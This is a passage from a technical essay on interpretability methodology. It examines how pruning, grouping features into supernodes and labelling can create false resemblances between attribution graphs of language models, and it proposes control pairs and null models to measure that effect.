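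The arrows then match in strength as well as direction. In the chain, b takes all its input from a, so its share and its weight in the average are both 1. Feature c takes all its input from b, which is inside the group, so its weight is 0. The arrow from a to the group is therefore (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) / (1 + 0) = 1. In the fork, b and c both take all their input from a, so the arrow is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (1 + 1) = 1. The output takes all its input from the group in both graphs, so the arrow from the group to the output is also 1.

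A plain average without frac_external would have given 0.5 for the chain and 1 for the fork. The weighting is useful because without it, a long series of near-duplicates would weaken the arrow into their group. But here it removes the last visible difference between the two mechanisms.

Analysts would catch the problem if they enforced the preference for members that promote each other. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so this preference can only mean that earlier members should promote later ones. An analyst could then group b and c in the chain, where b promotes c, but would have to draw them as separate boxes in the fork, where no edge connects them. The two diagrams would therefore differ.

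But Ameisen and colleagues only say that they "generally want" this. They justify the "Digital" group by its members' shared edges to later nodes and do not mention edges among the three. The *circuit-tracer* software also leaves grouping to the analyst, who makes a supernode by holding down the G key and clicking on nodes, according to its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

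Enforcing the rule strictly would also have drawbacks. Two features in the same layer can never have an edge between them, so the rule would break up groups of near-duplicates in one layer, which are often the most sensible groups. The rule would also need a minimum edge strength. If c in the fork took 5% of its input from b and 95% from a, then b would promote c and the group would satisfy the rule, even though the graph works almost entirely as a fork.

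A milder remedy is to allow such groups and publish how much of their members' input comes from inside the group. This share, the average of 1 − frac_external, is 0.5 for the chain and 0 for the fork. The software already computes frac_external to draw the arrows, so this would take no extra work.

The same ambiguity exists in the annotated Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B. The six features in its "Texas" group are in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. Each could activate the next, or each could respond to "Dallas" separately, and the diagram would show one "Texas" box either way. If the California features in the Oakland graph were arranged the other way, comparing the two diagrams would not reveal the difference. The six "Texas" features are all in different layers, so any two could be connected by an edge, and anyone could check all fifteen pairs in the public graph.

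In Ameisen and colleagues' study of addition, an analyst could easily merge two successive steps into one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, "lookup" features become active if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features then drive others for sums that end in 5. Working from text examples alone, the researchers at first mistook one of these lookup features for a sum feature. Had they kept that reading, they could reasonably have put both kinds in one "ends in 5" group, and the diagram would have shown the model finding the last digit in a single step.

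A feature that detects only sums of 5 needs an intermediate step. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds one contribution from each before applying its threshold, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6. Grouping these two kinds of feature into one supernode would hide the intermediate step.

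The researchers could correct themselves because they could chart each feature across all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. No equivalent chart exists for most language. Ameisen and colleagues think that broad categories in their other studies, such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request", probably merge features with specialised roles at different depths of the model.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

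Grouping can hide a lot, but Ameisen and colleagues give feature splitting as a reason not to compare individual features instead. In their main example, the "during" test, no feature was active on all twelve prompts, although a true "say during" feature would have been. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew larger.

The model may have a single mechanism for producing "during" that the transcoder has split into several features. Grouping those features would then recover that mechanism. Alternatively, the model may produce "during" through several mechanisms, perhaps one for historical periods and another for stages of a medical procedure. A "say during" supernode would then put different mechanisms under one name. Ameisen and colleagues allow for this second possibility, saying that each feature may represent a qualitatively different context for the word.

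The test is consistent with both explanations. The effect of transcoder size is too, because a larger transcoder can split one mechanism into smaller parts and can also separate mechanisms that a smaller one had merged.

Feature absorption, a related problem, is a stronger reason to group features. A specific feature sometimes activates in place of a general one, so the general feature no longer covers every case it should. For example, a feature for US cities might activate for all of them except New York and Los Angeles. The graphs for a prompt about Chicago and one about New York would then differ even if the model treated the two cities alike. Grouping the general feature with the New York feature would correctly remove this difference.

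Comparing the inputs of "say during" features can help show whether they are pieces of one mechanism or separate mechanisms. Their effects on the output can't settle the question, because they all promote "during", which is how they got the name. The features should respond to the same kinds of upstream information if they are pieces of one mechanism, and to different kinds if they are separate. The upstream features may be split too, so an analyst would have to compare inputs several steps back instead of just checking whether the same features appear.

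Researchers could also work in the real model and replace the feature active on the first prompt with the one active on the second. If both are pieces of one mechanism, they should have much the same effects on later features and on the output. This would test only the features' effects, not what activates them, so it would complement the comparison of inputs.

A third approach is to train another transcoder of the same size from a different random initialization. If the original divisions between features are arbitrary, the new features should divide the twelve prompts differently. If the same divisions return, they probably reflect something stable, although that could be a pattern in the training text rather than separate mechanisms. Results may well differ between supernodes, so a positive result for "say during" would not justify grouping in general.

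Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping "likely loses information". Anyone who reports that two graphs share a supernode could therefore list which of its features were active in each graph. Two "say during" supernodes with five active features in common are much better evidence of similarity than two that share only a label.

### How selective the Dallas annotation is

The annotated Dallas graph also shows that a hand-made diagram may cover little of the full graph. Birardi and Paulo, who use it as a reference point for their automated method, report that it has 21 features in five named supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. This replacement score means that about 70% of the influence from the input tokens to the output runs through error terms or features that the analyst left out.

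Birardi and Paulo give 21 features in their main text and 22 in an appendix because the annotation has 22 feature nodes, but one feature appears at two tokens. Three of the nodes, all at the final token "is", are not in any of the five supernodes.

Birardi and Paulo's method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes for the same prompt and reached a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Selection by hand may not explain the whole gap, because the two graphs use different dictionaries. Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. Hanna and colleagues say they also used a cross-layer transcoder for their Dallas study, but Neuronpedia lists the annotated graph under per-layer transcoders from GemmaScope, a set of Google DeepMind dictionaries with about 16,000 features per layer. When Anthropic released the tools, it also said that its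 Gemma graphs were based on GemmaScope.

The feature numbers also support this. The highest in the annotation is 15,589, which fits a dictionary with about 16,000 features per layer, while Birardi and Paulo show features numbered above 80,000.

Changing the dictionary can greatly affect these scores. For a prompt from patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. That 0.24 gap is about as large as the 0.23 gap between the automated and manual Dallas graphs. Completeness hardly changed in the patent example (0.80 against 0.78), so the 0.13 difference in completeness between the Dallas graphs more likely comes from how many features each includes. The patent example used a different model, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

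Annotations also differ in which supernodes they include. The diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku leads to a "say Austin" supernode. None of the five supernodes in the Gemma annotation has that name, though one of the ungrouped features may have the same role. The Gemma annotation has a "preposition followed by place name" supernode, which has no counterpart in the core of the Haiku diagram. Hanna and colleagues' claim to have reproduced the earlier result therefore depends mainly on finding "Texas" features and intervening on them, and much less on whether the complete diagrams match.

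### Grouping inside the dictionary

Some grouping happens before an analyst opens the graph, because one cross-layer feature can replace several per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, using a 10-million-feature dictionary of each kind. The average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

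Repetition inside the model probably explains part of the difference. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow larger from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively weaker unless later layers strengthen it. Per-layer transcoders tend to have a separate feature for each round of strengthening, and all of these features appear in the graph. A cross-layer transcoder can cover every round with one feature, which makes graphs easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature will break a path the analyst is tracing.

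In the per-layer graph for the analogy, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and a series of Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if these interactions occur in the model itself, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

The chain and the fork could therefore become indistinguishable even without manual grouping. If one cross-layer feature replaces both b and c, there is no edge between them to check, so even a strict rule about members promoting each other can't help. An analyst who suspects this can trace both prompts again with per-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and for a small Llama model.

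One advantage of dictionary grouping for comparisons is that training fixes it before anyone chooses the prompts, so nobody can adjust it to make a particular pair look alike. Any false resemblance it creates should also appear between unrelated prompts, where control pairs can reveal it. An analyst usually forms supernodes after seeing the graph, and often after forming a hypothesis, so manual grouping can make the pair of interest look more alike without affecting the controls.

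## Labels and the matching of groups across prompts

To compare two graphs, an analyst must decide which group in one corresponds to which group in the other. The analyst can match groups by the features they share, but a "Texas" group and a "California" group may share none. The analyst then has to rely on the labels. A badly chosen label can make groups that do different things seem to correspond, or make corresponding groups seem unrelated.

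### How a feature gets its label

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature mainly by reading text that activates it, both the strongest examples in a large dataset and a range of weaker ones. A list beside these examples shows the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses through its direct path to the output. If the meaning is still unclear, they may look at the feature's neighbours in the graph. They sometimes start from automatic labels but generally find human ones more reliable.

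Features in early and late layers tend to be easy to label, because early features respond to particular words and late features promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

Labelling a feature based on its neighbours causes a problem if the analyst later uses the label to compare graphs. Suppose an unclear feature lies between "Oakland" and "say Sacramento", and the analyst labels it "California" partly for that reason. This graph and the one it is compared with now both have a state between a city and a capital, but the analyst assumed part of that pattern when writing the label.

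Automatic labels can have a similar problem. Patel and colleagues show the original prompt to the language model that describes each feature and instruct the model to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. But the prompt is most likely to change the labels of ambiguous features.

### How labels pair the groups

To match a group labeled "Texas" in one graph with a group labeled "California" in another, an analyst has to supply a more general description that fits both, such as "the state containing the city", which is not in either graph.

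A program can also match labels. To check whether a graph contained the intermediate step, Patel and colleagues searched its supernode labels for the name of the state or country, ignoring capital letters and some word endings. The search wrongly matched "University" with "University of Budapest" and failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal", so they corrected these errors by hand. It also accepted both "say Islam" and "Islam location" as matches for "Islam", although their grouping instructions strictly separate groups that promote a concept from groups that represent it. This kind of search is adequate for checking whether a concept is present, but it could pair groups with different functions.

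Birardi and Paulo use broader categories. They divide each of four types of prompt into an input, an intermediate and an answer. In one test they used only the features for the intermediate, suppressing those from one prompt and amplifying those from another, and counted how often the second prompt's answer appeared:

| Prompt type | Input | Intermediate | Answer | Successful swaps, intermediate only |
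|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | City | State | Capital | 24.1% |
| Books | Character | Book | Author | 63.3% |
| Products | Product | Company | Founder | 9.1% |
| Paintings | Painting | Painter | Painter's first name | 1.1% |

The groups in the "intermediate" column share an abstract label, but their effects on the answer range from very large to almost none. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. For example, paintings may do badly because first names such as "Claude" have many other associations. Still, the label "intermediate" alone isn't enough to predict a group's effect on the answer.

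### Choosing the level of description

Compare the Dallas prompt with an invented one, "The capital of the country containing Split is", which a model should complete with "Zagreb". An analyst could accurately label the middle group in each graph at several levels:

| Level of description | Dallas graph | Split graph | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named place | Texas | Croatia | No |
| Kind of place | A state | A country | Close |
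| Relation to the city | Region containing the city | Region containing the city | Yes |
| Position in the reasoning | Intermediate concept | Intermediate concept | Yes, as in every two-step prompt |

The 100 prompts of Patel and colleagues form 4,950 possible pairs, and how many of them match depends on the level of the labels. Half of the prompts have a US state as the intermediate step and half have a country. If no state or country appears twice, no pairs match at the level of named places. At the level of "a state" or "a country", 2,450 pairs match, or 49%. At the level of "intermediate concept", all of them match, provided that every graph contains the step. The model, the features and the groups are the same at all three levels.

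If an analyst collects two-step prompts and labels whatever lies in the middle of each graph an "intermediate concept", the labels will match whenever the model uses an intermediate step. Knowing that the model uses such a step is still useful, but it is a finding about each prompt separately.

The level of detail can also change between graphs without anyone noticing. Patel and colleagues tell their grouping model to judge detail relative to the prompt, so on the Dallas prompt it may merge the surrounding Southern states while keeping Texas separate. On a prompt about Tulsa, the same Texas features could end up in a group called "nearby states". This makes each graph easier to read, but a reader comparing labels would miss that the two graphs share features.

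A label that only repeats a word can cause the opposite error. One feature in their Dallas graph responds to "capital" in texts about loans and raising money. If its label were just "capital", the feature would seem to match features about capital cities. Their pipeline avoids this by labelling the feature "capital (economics)".

An analyst who chooses the level of description after seeing both graphs can nearly always find a phrase broad enough to cover both groups. Analysts should therefore fix the level before comparing the graphs. For instance, they could decide that a match requires "a named state or country containing the city in the prompt" and apply that definition to every pair, including the control pairs. If several levels seem reasonable, they can report the result at each.

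### Labelling errors in addition

Even at a fixed level, a label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous errors when they labelled addition features from text examples alone. In one case, they mistook a lookup feature for a sum feature, labelling it "sum ends in 5" when the correct label was "_6 + _9".

A "_6 + _9" feature is easy to mislabel as "sum ends in 5". In ordinary text, a sum such as 36 + 59 is usually followed by a number ending in 5, so the example texts fit both labels. The promoted tokens don't distinguish the labels either, because "_6 + _9" features directly promote numbers ending in 5. The two labels differ on a sum such as 7 + 8, which would activate a "sum ends in 5" feature but not a "_6 + _9" feature. A chart of every addition includes such sums, but a page of the feature's strongest examples shows only where it is active.

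Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features that represent rough size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but this may have been only because those inputs were common in the dataset. Automatic labelling has not solved the problem. Patel and colleagues found their labels for arithmetic too coarse to capture the known structure.

Errors like these are probably more common where no such chart exists. One example is the broad "harmful request" label, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect merges distinct roles. In their work on refusals, general "harmful request" features took input from features for many specific kinds of harm. If an analyst gave the general and specific features the same label, a graph in which a specific feature led directly to a refusal would look like one in which the specific feature first activated a general one.

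### Descriptions of what a group does

*ADAG* tested descriptions of whole groups. It used eight supernodes that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These groups contain MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. A human expert and a language model each described which words in the prompt activate a group and which next tokens it promotes or suppresses.

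Another language model, called a simulator, then used each description to predict how strongly each word would contribute to the group's activation, or how much the group would promote or suppress each possible next token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values. A score of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.

| Mean correlation over eight groups | Human descriptions | Model descriptions |
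|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because only the best of its 20 attempts at each description counted. Even without that comparison, the human score for outputs is weak, since a correlation of 0.648 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation in the groups' effects. The difference between input and output scores was largest for the "state" group, where the human description scored 0.933 for what activates the group and 0.477 for what it promotes. Different simulators judged inputs and outputs, so those scores are only roughly comparable. But the same simulator judged the human and model descriptions of outputs, so the gap between them suggests that the expert could have written better output descriptions.

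Weak output descriptions matter because two groups have the same role only if they also affect the model's output in similar ways. Suppose similar words activate two "state" groups, but one promotes the state's capital and the other promotes the state's name, which would be the wrong answer. Their labels would match even though the groups promote different answers.

Automatic labels have this problem too. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that automatic labels based on the text that activates a feature fail to capture the feature's causal effect on the output. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes captured this effect better, and combining the two worked best overall. Analysts could give each group one label for what activates it and another for what it promotes, and match groups across prompts only when both labels agree.

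*ADAG* scores full descriptions, but readers of a diagram usually see only a short label. A language model writes these labels by summarising the descriptions, and its wording can vary. Cluster 36 is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one appendix table and "state tokens" in another, though it appears to be the same cluster. A reader would easily match the first label with "Dallas Texas", but could match the second with almost any group about states.

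### Labels that fit many features

An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features without imitating a layer's computation. The experts had used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. Many of the labels concern grammar, so the rate of shared labels may be lower for a more varied set of features.

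All 101 features may respond to plural nouns, but the experts noted differences among them, such as activity mainly in algebra or in scientific text. Two graphs that each contain a "plural nouns" group could therefore have quite different features in that group.

The usual tests of labels don't detect this, because they measure only whether a label predicts when its feature is active. McCann proposed but did not run a test of whether a judge could use the label to tell a feature's texts from those of its most similar neighbours. Patel and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which a language model saw the evidence for one feature and had to pick that feature's description from ten options. It chose correctly 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance.

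Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia labels it as third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. If the feature appeared in a graph, an analyst relying on the label could pair it with any group of verb features.

Labels can create false differences too. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features whose labels describe a topic or meaning and tested them on the same sentences in several languages. The features failed to activate on Serbian versions up to four times as often as on English paraphrases. Karne treats this as an upper bound because the method selected features that were active on the English sentences. But the features also failed to activate on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text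 in Latin script, and the selection doesn't explain that gap. A group could therefore be missing from a Serbian graph because its features activate less reliably on Serbian text, even if the model represents the concept in some other way.

Rewording within one language can have a similar effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some features with clear top examples did not activate when the same meaning was worded differently, especially those that rarely activate.

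### The "say X" slot

Labels such as "say Austin" are useful for features that are hard to describe by what activates them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description.

Analysts comparing graphs can fit almost any answer into the label "say X". Late features that promote the output token tend to influence it strongly, so they are likely to survive pruning on any prompt. The Dallas graph has "say Austin", the acronym graph has "say DAG" and the graph for the World War II question has "say B". If an analyst reduces all of these to "say the answer", the graphs' last steps match even though the tasks have little in common.

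Birardi and Paulo's labelling rules make such matches even more likely. Their program gives "Say X" labels to features from layer 7 onwards that are most active on function words such as "is" or "the". It takes X from a nearby content word, up to seven tokens away, without measuring which tokens the feature promotes.

One of the "Say (founder)" features reaches its highest activation, 22.4, on the last word of "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", where a person's name should come next. Its activation is at most 3.1 on the other test prompts, including those that end in the word "founder". The feature may therefore promote founders' names rather than the word "founder".

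There is also good evidence that some "say X" groups do what their labels suggest. *ADAG* switched off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, the model's top answer changed from "Austin" (96.5% probability) to "Texas" (93.4%). On the corresponding California question, the top answer became "California" (87.1%). The model could still identify the state but no longer gave its capital, as expected after removing a "say a capital" group.

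The cluster is the same set of neurons in these two prompts, and removing it has a similar effect in both, so the prompts share more than a label. The result supports the specific label "say a capital", which would not fit a prompt about basketball. Analysts can keep their labels this specific, or they can leave "say the answer" groups out of the count and compare only the steps that lead to them.

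## Measuring how much resemblance each step adds

Pruning, grouping and labelling can each make two graphs look more alike. To measure how much a step adds for a given pair of prompts, an analyst needs similarity scores from before and after the step. The analyst also needs scores for pairs of unrelated prompts that went through the same steps, because some steps make almost any two graphs look alike.

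### Scores that need no groups

A program can compare two graphs by their feature numbers before anyone has grouped anything. Three simple scores are available:

| Score | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap | Features in both graphs ÷ features in either | Counts weak and strong features equally |
| Influence-weighted overlap | Sum of each feature's smaller influence ÷ sum of its larger influence | Ignores the connections between features |
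| Edge overlap | Edges in both graphs ÷ edges in either | Counts an edge only if both of its ends match |

Feature overlap is Jaccard overlap computed on features, and its values can look misleadingly low. Two graphs of equal size that share half their features score only 0.33, and they must share two-thirds to score 0.50. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which compares the circuits behind a model's responses to low and high "anchor" numbers, therefore also reports the fraction of each circuit that appears in the other.

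The Dallas and Oakland graphs of Birardi and Paulo share 148 features, and another 117 appear in only one graph, so their feature overlap is 148/265, or 0.56. Weighting the features by influence makes little difference for this pair. The shared features carry 62.9% of the influence in each graph, and the unshared ones carry 21.7% in the Dallas graph and 19.5% in the Oakland graph. The influence-weighted overlap is therefore at most 62.9 / (62.9 + 21.7 + 19.5), or 0.60, reached only if every shared feature has the same influence in both graphs.

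Edge overlap would probably be much lower. About 72% of the features in each graph also appear in the other. If edges were spread evenly across the features, only about 52% of edges (0.72 × 0.72) would have both ends in the other graph, which would limit edge overlap to about 0.35.

Two circuits can have a fairly high edge overlap without being interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different variants of the same task, using the top 5% of edges. Average overlaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Two variants of an entity-binding task had an overlap of 0.46, but the circuit from one scored only 39% on the other for faithfulness, a measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The second variant's own circuit scored 93%.

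All three scores also fail to match features that have the same function but different numbers, such as the Texas and California features. This lowers edge overlap the most. For example, if two graphs are each a chain of four features and differ only in the second, they share three of five distinct features, for a feature overlap of 0.60, but only one of five distinct edges, for an edge overlap of 0.20. Feature splitting, as in the "during" test, lowers the scores in the same way.

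A low score is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism. The scores are more useful as a starting point, because no analyst's judgment has gone into them yet.

### What prompts share before anyone groups them

Birardi and Paulo measured feature overlap for 97 entities in the four domains of their steering experiments, using five differently worded prompts for each entity that all called for the same answer. The scores compare the graphs of different entities, such as Texas and California, although the paper describes them as overlap across phrasings. The pair counts match every possible pairing of the 50 states (1,225 pairs) and of the 21, 14 and 12 entities in the other domains. The scores therefore don't measure how similar the graphs for one entity remain when its prompt is reworded.

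| Domain | Pairs | Feature overlap | Early layers | Late layers | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 1.85 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 1.89 |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 3.02 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 1.43 |

In every domain the overlap was higher than chance (p < 0.001) in a permutation test, which repeats a calculation many times on randomly shuffled data to see how often chance alone produces a result at least as high. This test is easy to pass here because prompts in the same domain are the same kind of question in similar words. Comparing these overlaps with those of pairs from different domains, such as a state and a painting, would be more informative. The 97 entities form 3,064 such pairs, and the graphs for them already exist, but the published overlaps are all within domains.

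The Dallas and Oakland graphs, the best-known analogous pair, are also unusually alike. Birardi and Paulo put them at about the 93rd percentile of similarity among pairs of US states.

In separate evidence on rewording, the token on which a feature was most active matched across wordings 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain. This suggests that individual features behave consistently, but two wordings could still produce graphs with different features.

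The shared features are mostly in the early layers, which respond largely to the words of the prompt. In the US domain, features that appeared in both graphs and stayed in the same supernode carried 74.6% of the influence in the early layers but only 16.3% in the late ones. For books, the figures were 39.7% and 4.3%. A single score for the whole graph can therefore be high mainly because two prompts have similar wording, even if the model produces the answers in different ways. Reporting overlap separately for early, middle and late layers would show this.

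Birardi and Paulo also checked whether a shared feature ended up in the same supernode in both graphs:

| Shared features that were | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same supernode | 76.6% | 47.5% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Regrouped | 16.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% | 9.9% |
| Inconsistent | 7.3% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

A regrouped feature moves to the corresponding supernode for the new entity, while an inconsistent feature moves to an unrelated one. The high rate of inconsistency for books may arise because the program handles literary names poorly.

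Regrouping can hide a real resemblance from someone who compares only the supernode names. Of the 148 features that the Dallas and Oakland graphs share, 15 are under "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph but "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four are under "Texas" in the first but "California" in the second. These features can't stand for Austin or Texas alone, and some may represent state capitals or US states in general.

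Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for features that recur across many prompts. Their graphs trace back from the score of a linear probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal activity) rather than from the next token. They used 100 prompts for each of four concepts, which were toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they chose the features whose presence in a graph best predicted the probe's score. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, although the graphs otherwise varied a lot. They conclude that the graphs for a concept share a stable core.

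Some of that difference comes from how they chose the features. A feature that appears in only one graph out of 100 can't predict much about the other 99, so a search for good predictors will favour features that recur. To allow for this, they could shuffle the probe scores among the prompts, choose the best predictors again and count how often those appear.

The core may also reflect the dataset more than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review. Another feature appeared in 71 reasoning graphs and no simple recall graphs. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in the reasoning dataset's questions. Both features do recur, but this may have little to do with how the model represents sentiment or reasoning.

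Palit and colleagues also compared truthfulness graphs with reasoning graphs, as the two most closely related concepts. Average overlap stayed below 0.07 at every combination of layers. This could be a control for the overlap between two prompts about the same concept, but they describe that overlap as low too. Graphs with low overlap can still share a core. If two graphs have 300 features each and share a core of 20, their overlap is 20/580, or 0.03.

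### Scoring four stages with control pairs

An analyst can measure how much resemblance each step adds by scoring the pair of interest on the raw graphs and again after pruning, after grouping and after labelling. The analyst also puts a set of control pairs through the same steps and scores them at the same points.

Feature overlap is enough to compare raw or pruned graphs. After grouping, the analyst compares groups instead of features, and needs a rule for when two unnamed groups match, such as a minimum similarity between the texts that activate them. After labelling, two groups match if both labels fit a description at the level the analyst chose in advance. Because the rule changes from stage to stage, a rise in similarity from 0.30 to 0.70 is hard to interpret without comparing each score with those of control pairs at the same stage.

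Here is an example with invented figures:

| Stage | Pair of interest | Average control pair | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pruned | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grouped | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Labelled | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The score rose from 0.15 for the raw graphs to 0.90 after the final step. The control pairs' score also rose by 0.75, so the excess over the controls did not change.

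Pruning raises the resemblance within the pair of interest by 0.15 and within the controls by 0.07. The procedure itself produces the 0.07 that the controls share, and the remaining 0.08 is evidence that pruning uncovered something these two prompts have in common. Grouping produces the largest rise, 0.40, but adds almost no evidence because the controls rise by 0.38. Labelling adds 0.20 to the pair and 0.30 to the controls, so it makes the two diagrams look more alike but halves the pair's excess over the controls.

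Near the top of the scale, however, the excess can be misleading, because if control pairs average 0.80, no pair can exceed that average by more than 0.20. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the excess over chance by the largest excess possible. It would give 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 after grouping and 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 after labelling, so labelling would seem to have helped.

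The spread of the control scores can show which reading is right. Suppose 2 of 100 control pairs score at least 0.70 after grouping, and 20 of 100 score at least 0.90 after labelling. Labelling then weakened the evidence, because the pair of interest stands out less from unrelated pairs than it did after grouping. If no control pair had come close to 0.90, labelling would have strengthened the evidence.

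Graphs for 15 unrelated prompts are enough for a hundred control pairs, since pairing each graph with every other gives 105. Annotating 15 graphs by hand would take 15 to 30 hours, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. The pairs share graphs, so they are not fully independent, but they would still give a reasonable idea of the spread.

Control prompts should resemble the prompts being studied in length and wording, because shared wording alone raises the overlap. A control for the Dallas prompt could be "The third letter of the word 'garden' is", which has a similar sentence structure but a different task. The analyst also has to group nodes as generously for the control pairs as for the pairs being studied.

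Li and Subramani (2026) provide an example of what control pairs can reveal, though for a different kind of circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they used two automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five language models. Among circuits whose units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, the choice of method affected the resemblance more than the choice of task did. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when they came from the same method, EAP-IG, while circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when they came from different methods.

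This result weakens some earlier claims. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a circuit for identifying indirect objects shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that such overlap could also come from parts that every task needs. In their study, even addition and science questions had heavily overlapping circuits. For circuits found with EAP-IG, switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

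Smaller units gave nearly the opposite result. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons, circuits for different tasks had almost no overlap, except for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. But circuits for prompts within the same task also had little in common. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of about 4% of each prompt's circuit. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results.

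If transcoder features also behave this way, unrelated attribution graphs will start out with little in common, so a high overlap between raw graphs would be quite informative. Most of the resemblance between two finished diagrams would then have to come from the later steps, whether those steps recover a common mechanism or create a false match.

### Structure that every attribution graph has

Some resemblances appear in any two attribution graphs because of how the software builds them. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. The graph starts from the output and includes only what affects it, so every feature has a path to the output. Paths that start at many tokens must converge on a few candidate answers. Reporting that two prompts both show "information flowing from the input words through intermediate concepts to the answer" therefore comes close to describing the method.

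Grouping further reduces the number of possible patterns. Suppose an analyst draws three boxes in order of depth, with the output last. Three arrows are possible: first to second, first to third, and second to third. Every box needs a route to the output, so the arrow from second to third must be present, and the first box must have at least one of the other two. Only three diagrams meet both conditions. If all three were equally common, two unrelated prompts would produce the same diagram a third of the time.

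The number of possible diagrams rises to 21 with four boxes and 315 with five, so matching shapes become more meaningful as the diagrams grow. This assumes that the analyst did not choose the boxes to produce a match and that the groups don't overlap in depth. If one group has features in layers 4 and 20 and another has features in layer 10, arrows can run both ways between them, even though the original graph has no cycles.

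Other methods also build patterns into their results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures importance by comparing the model's activity on a normal prompt with its activity on an altered one. The first 17 token positions received an importance of exactly zero in all 75 runs because the two prompts were identical up to that point. Someone comparing the runs without knowing this might mistake these zeros for a regularity in the model.

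Something similar may explain part of a stability result from Palit and colleagues. They traced graphs for the same prompt back from adjacent layers and found that the overlap between the graphs levelled off at about 0.9 by the intermediate layers. They see this as a sign that the concept's circuit settles early, but graphs traced from layers 14 and 15 cover the same first 14 layers of the same computation, so a large overlap would be likely anyway.

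### Null models and what each holds fixed

A null model shows how much resemblance to expect without a shared mechanism. It holds some properties of the graphs fixed and randomises or replaces others. Four of them suit attribution graphs:

| Null model | Holds fixed | Changes | Resemblance it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | The model, dictionary, thresholds and grouping method | The task | Anything that most pairs of prompts share |
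| Shuffled group membership | Both graphs, and the number and size of the groups | Which features are in each group | Arrows that appear between almost any groups of that size |
| Rewired edges | The features, their layers, and how many edges enter and leave each one | Which features the edges connect | Patterns due to layering and density |
| Randomly initialised model | The architecture, the text and the way of training the dictionary | What the model learned | Features and patterns that need no learning |

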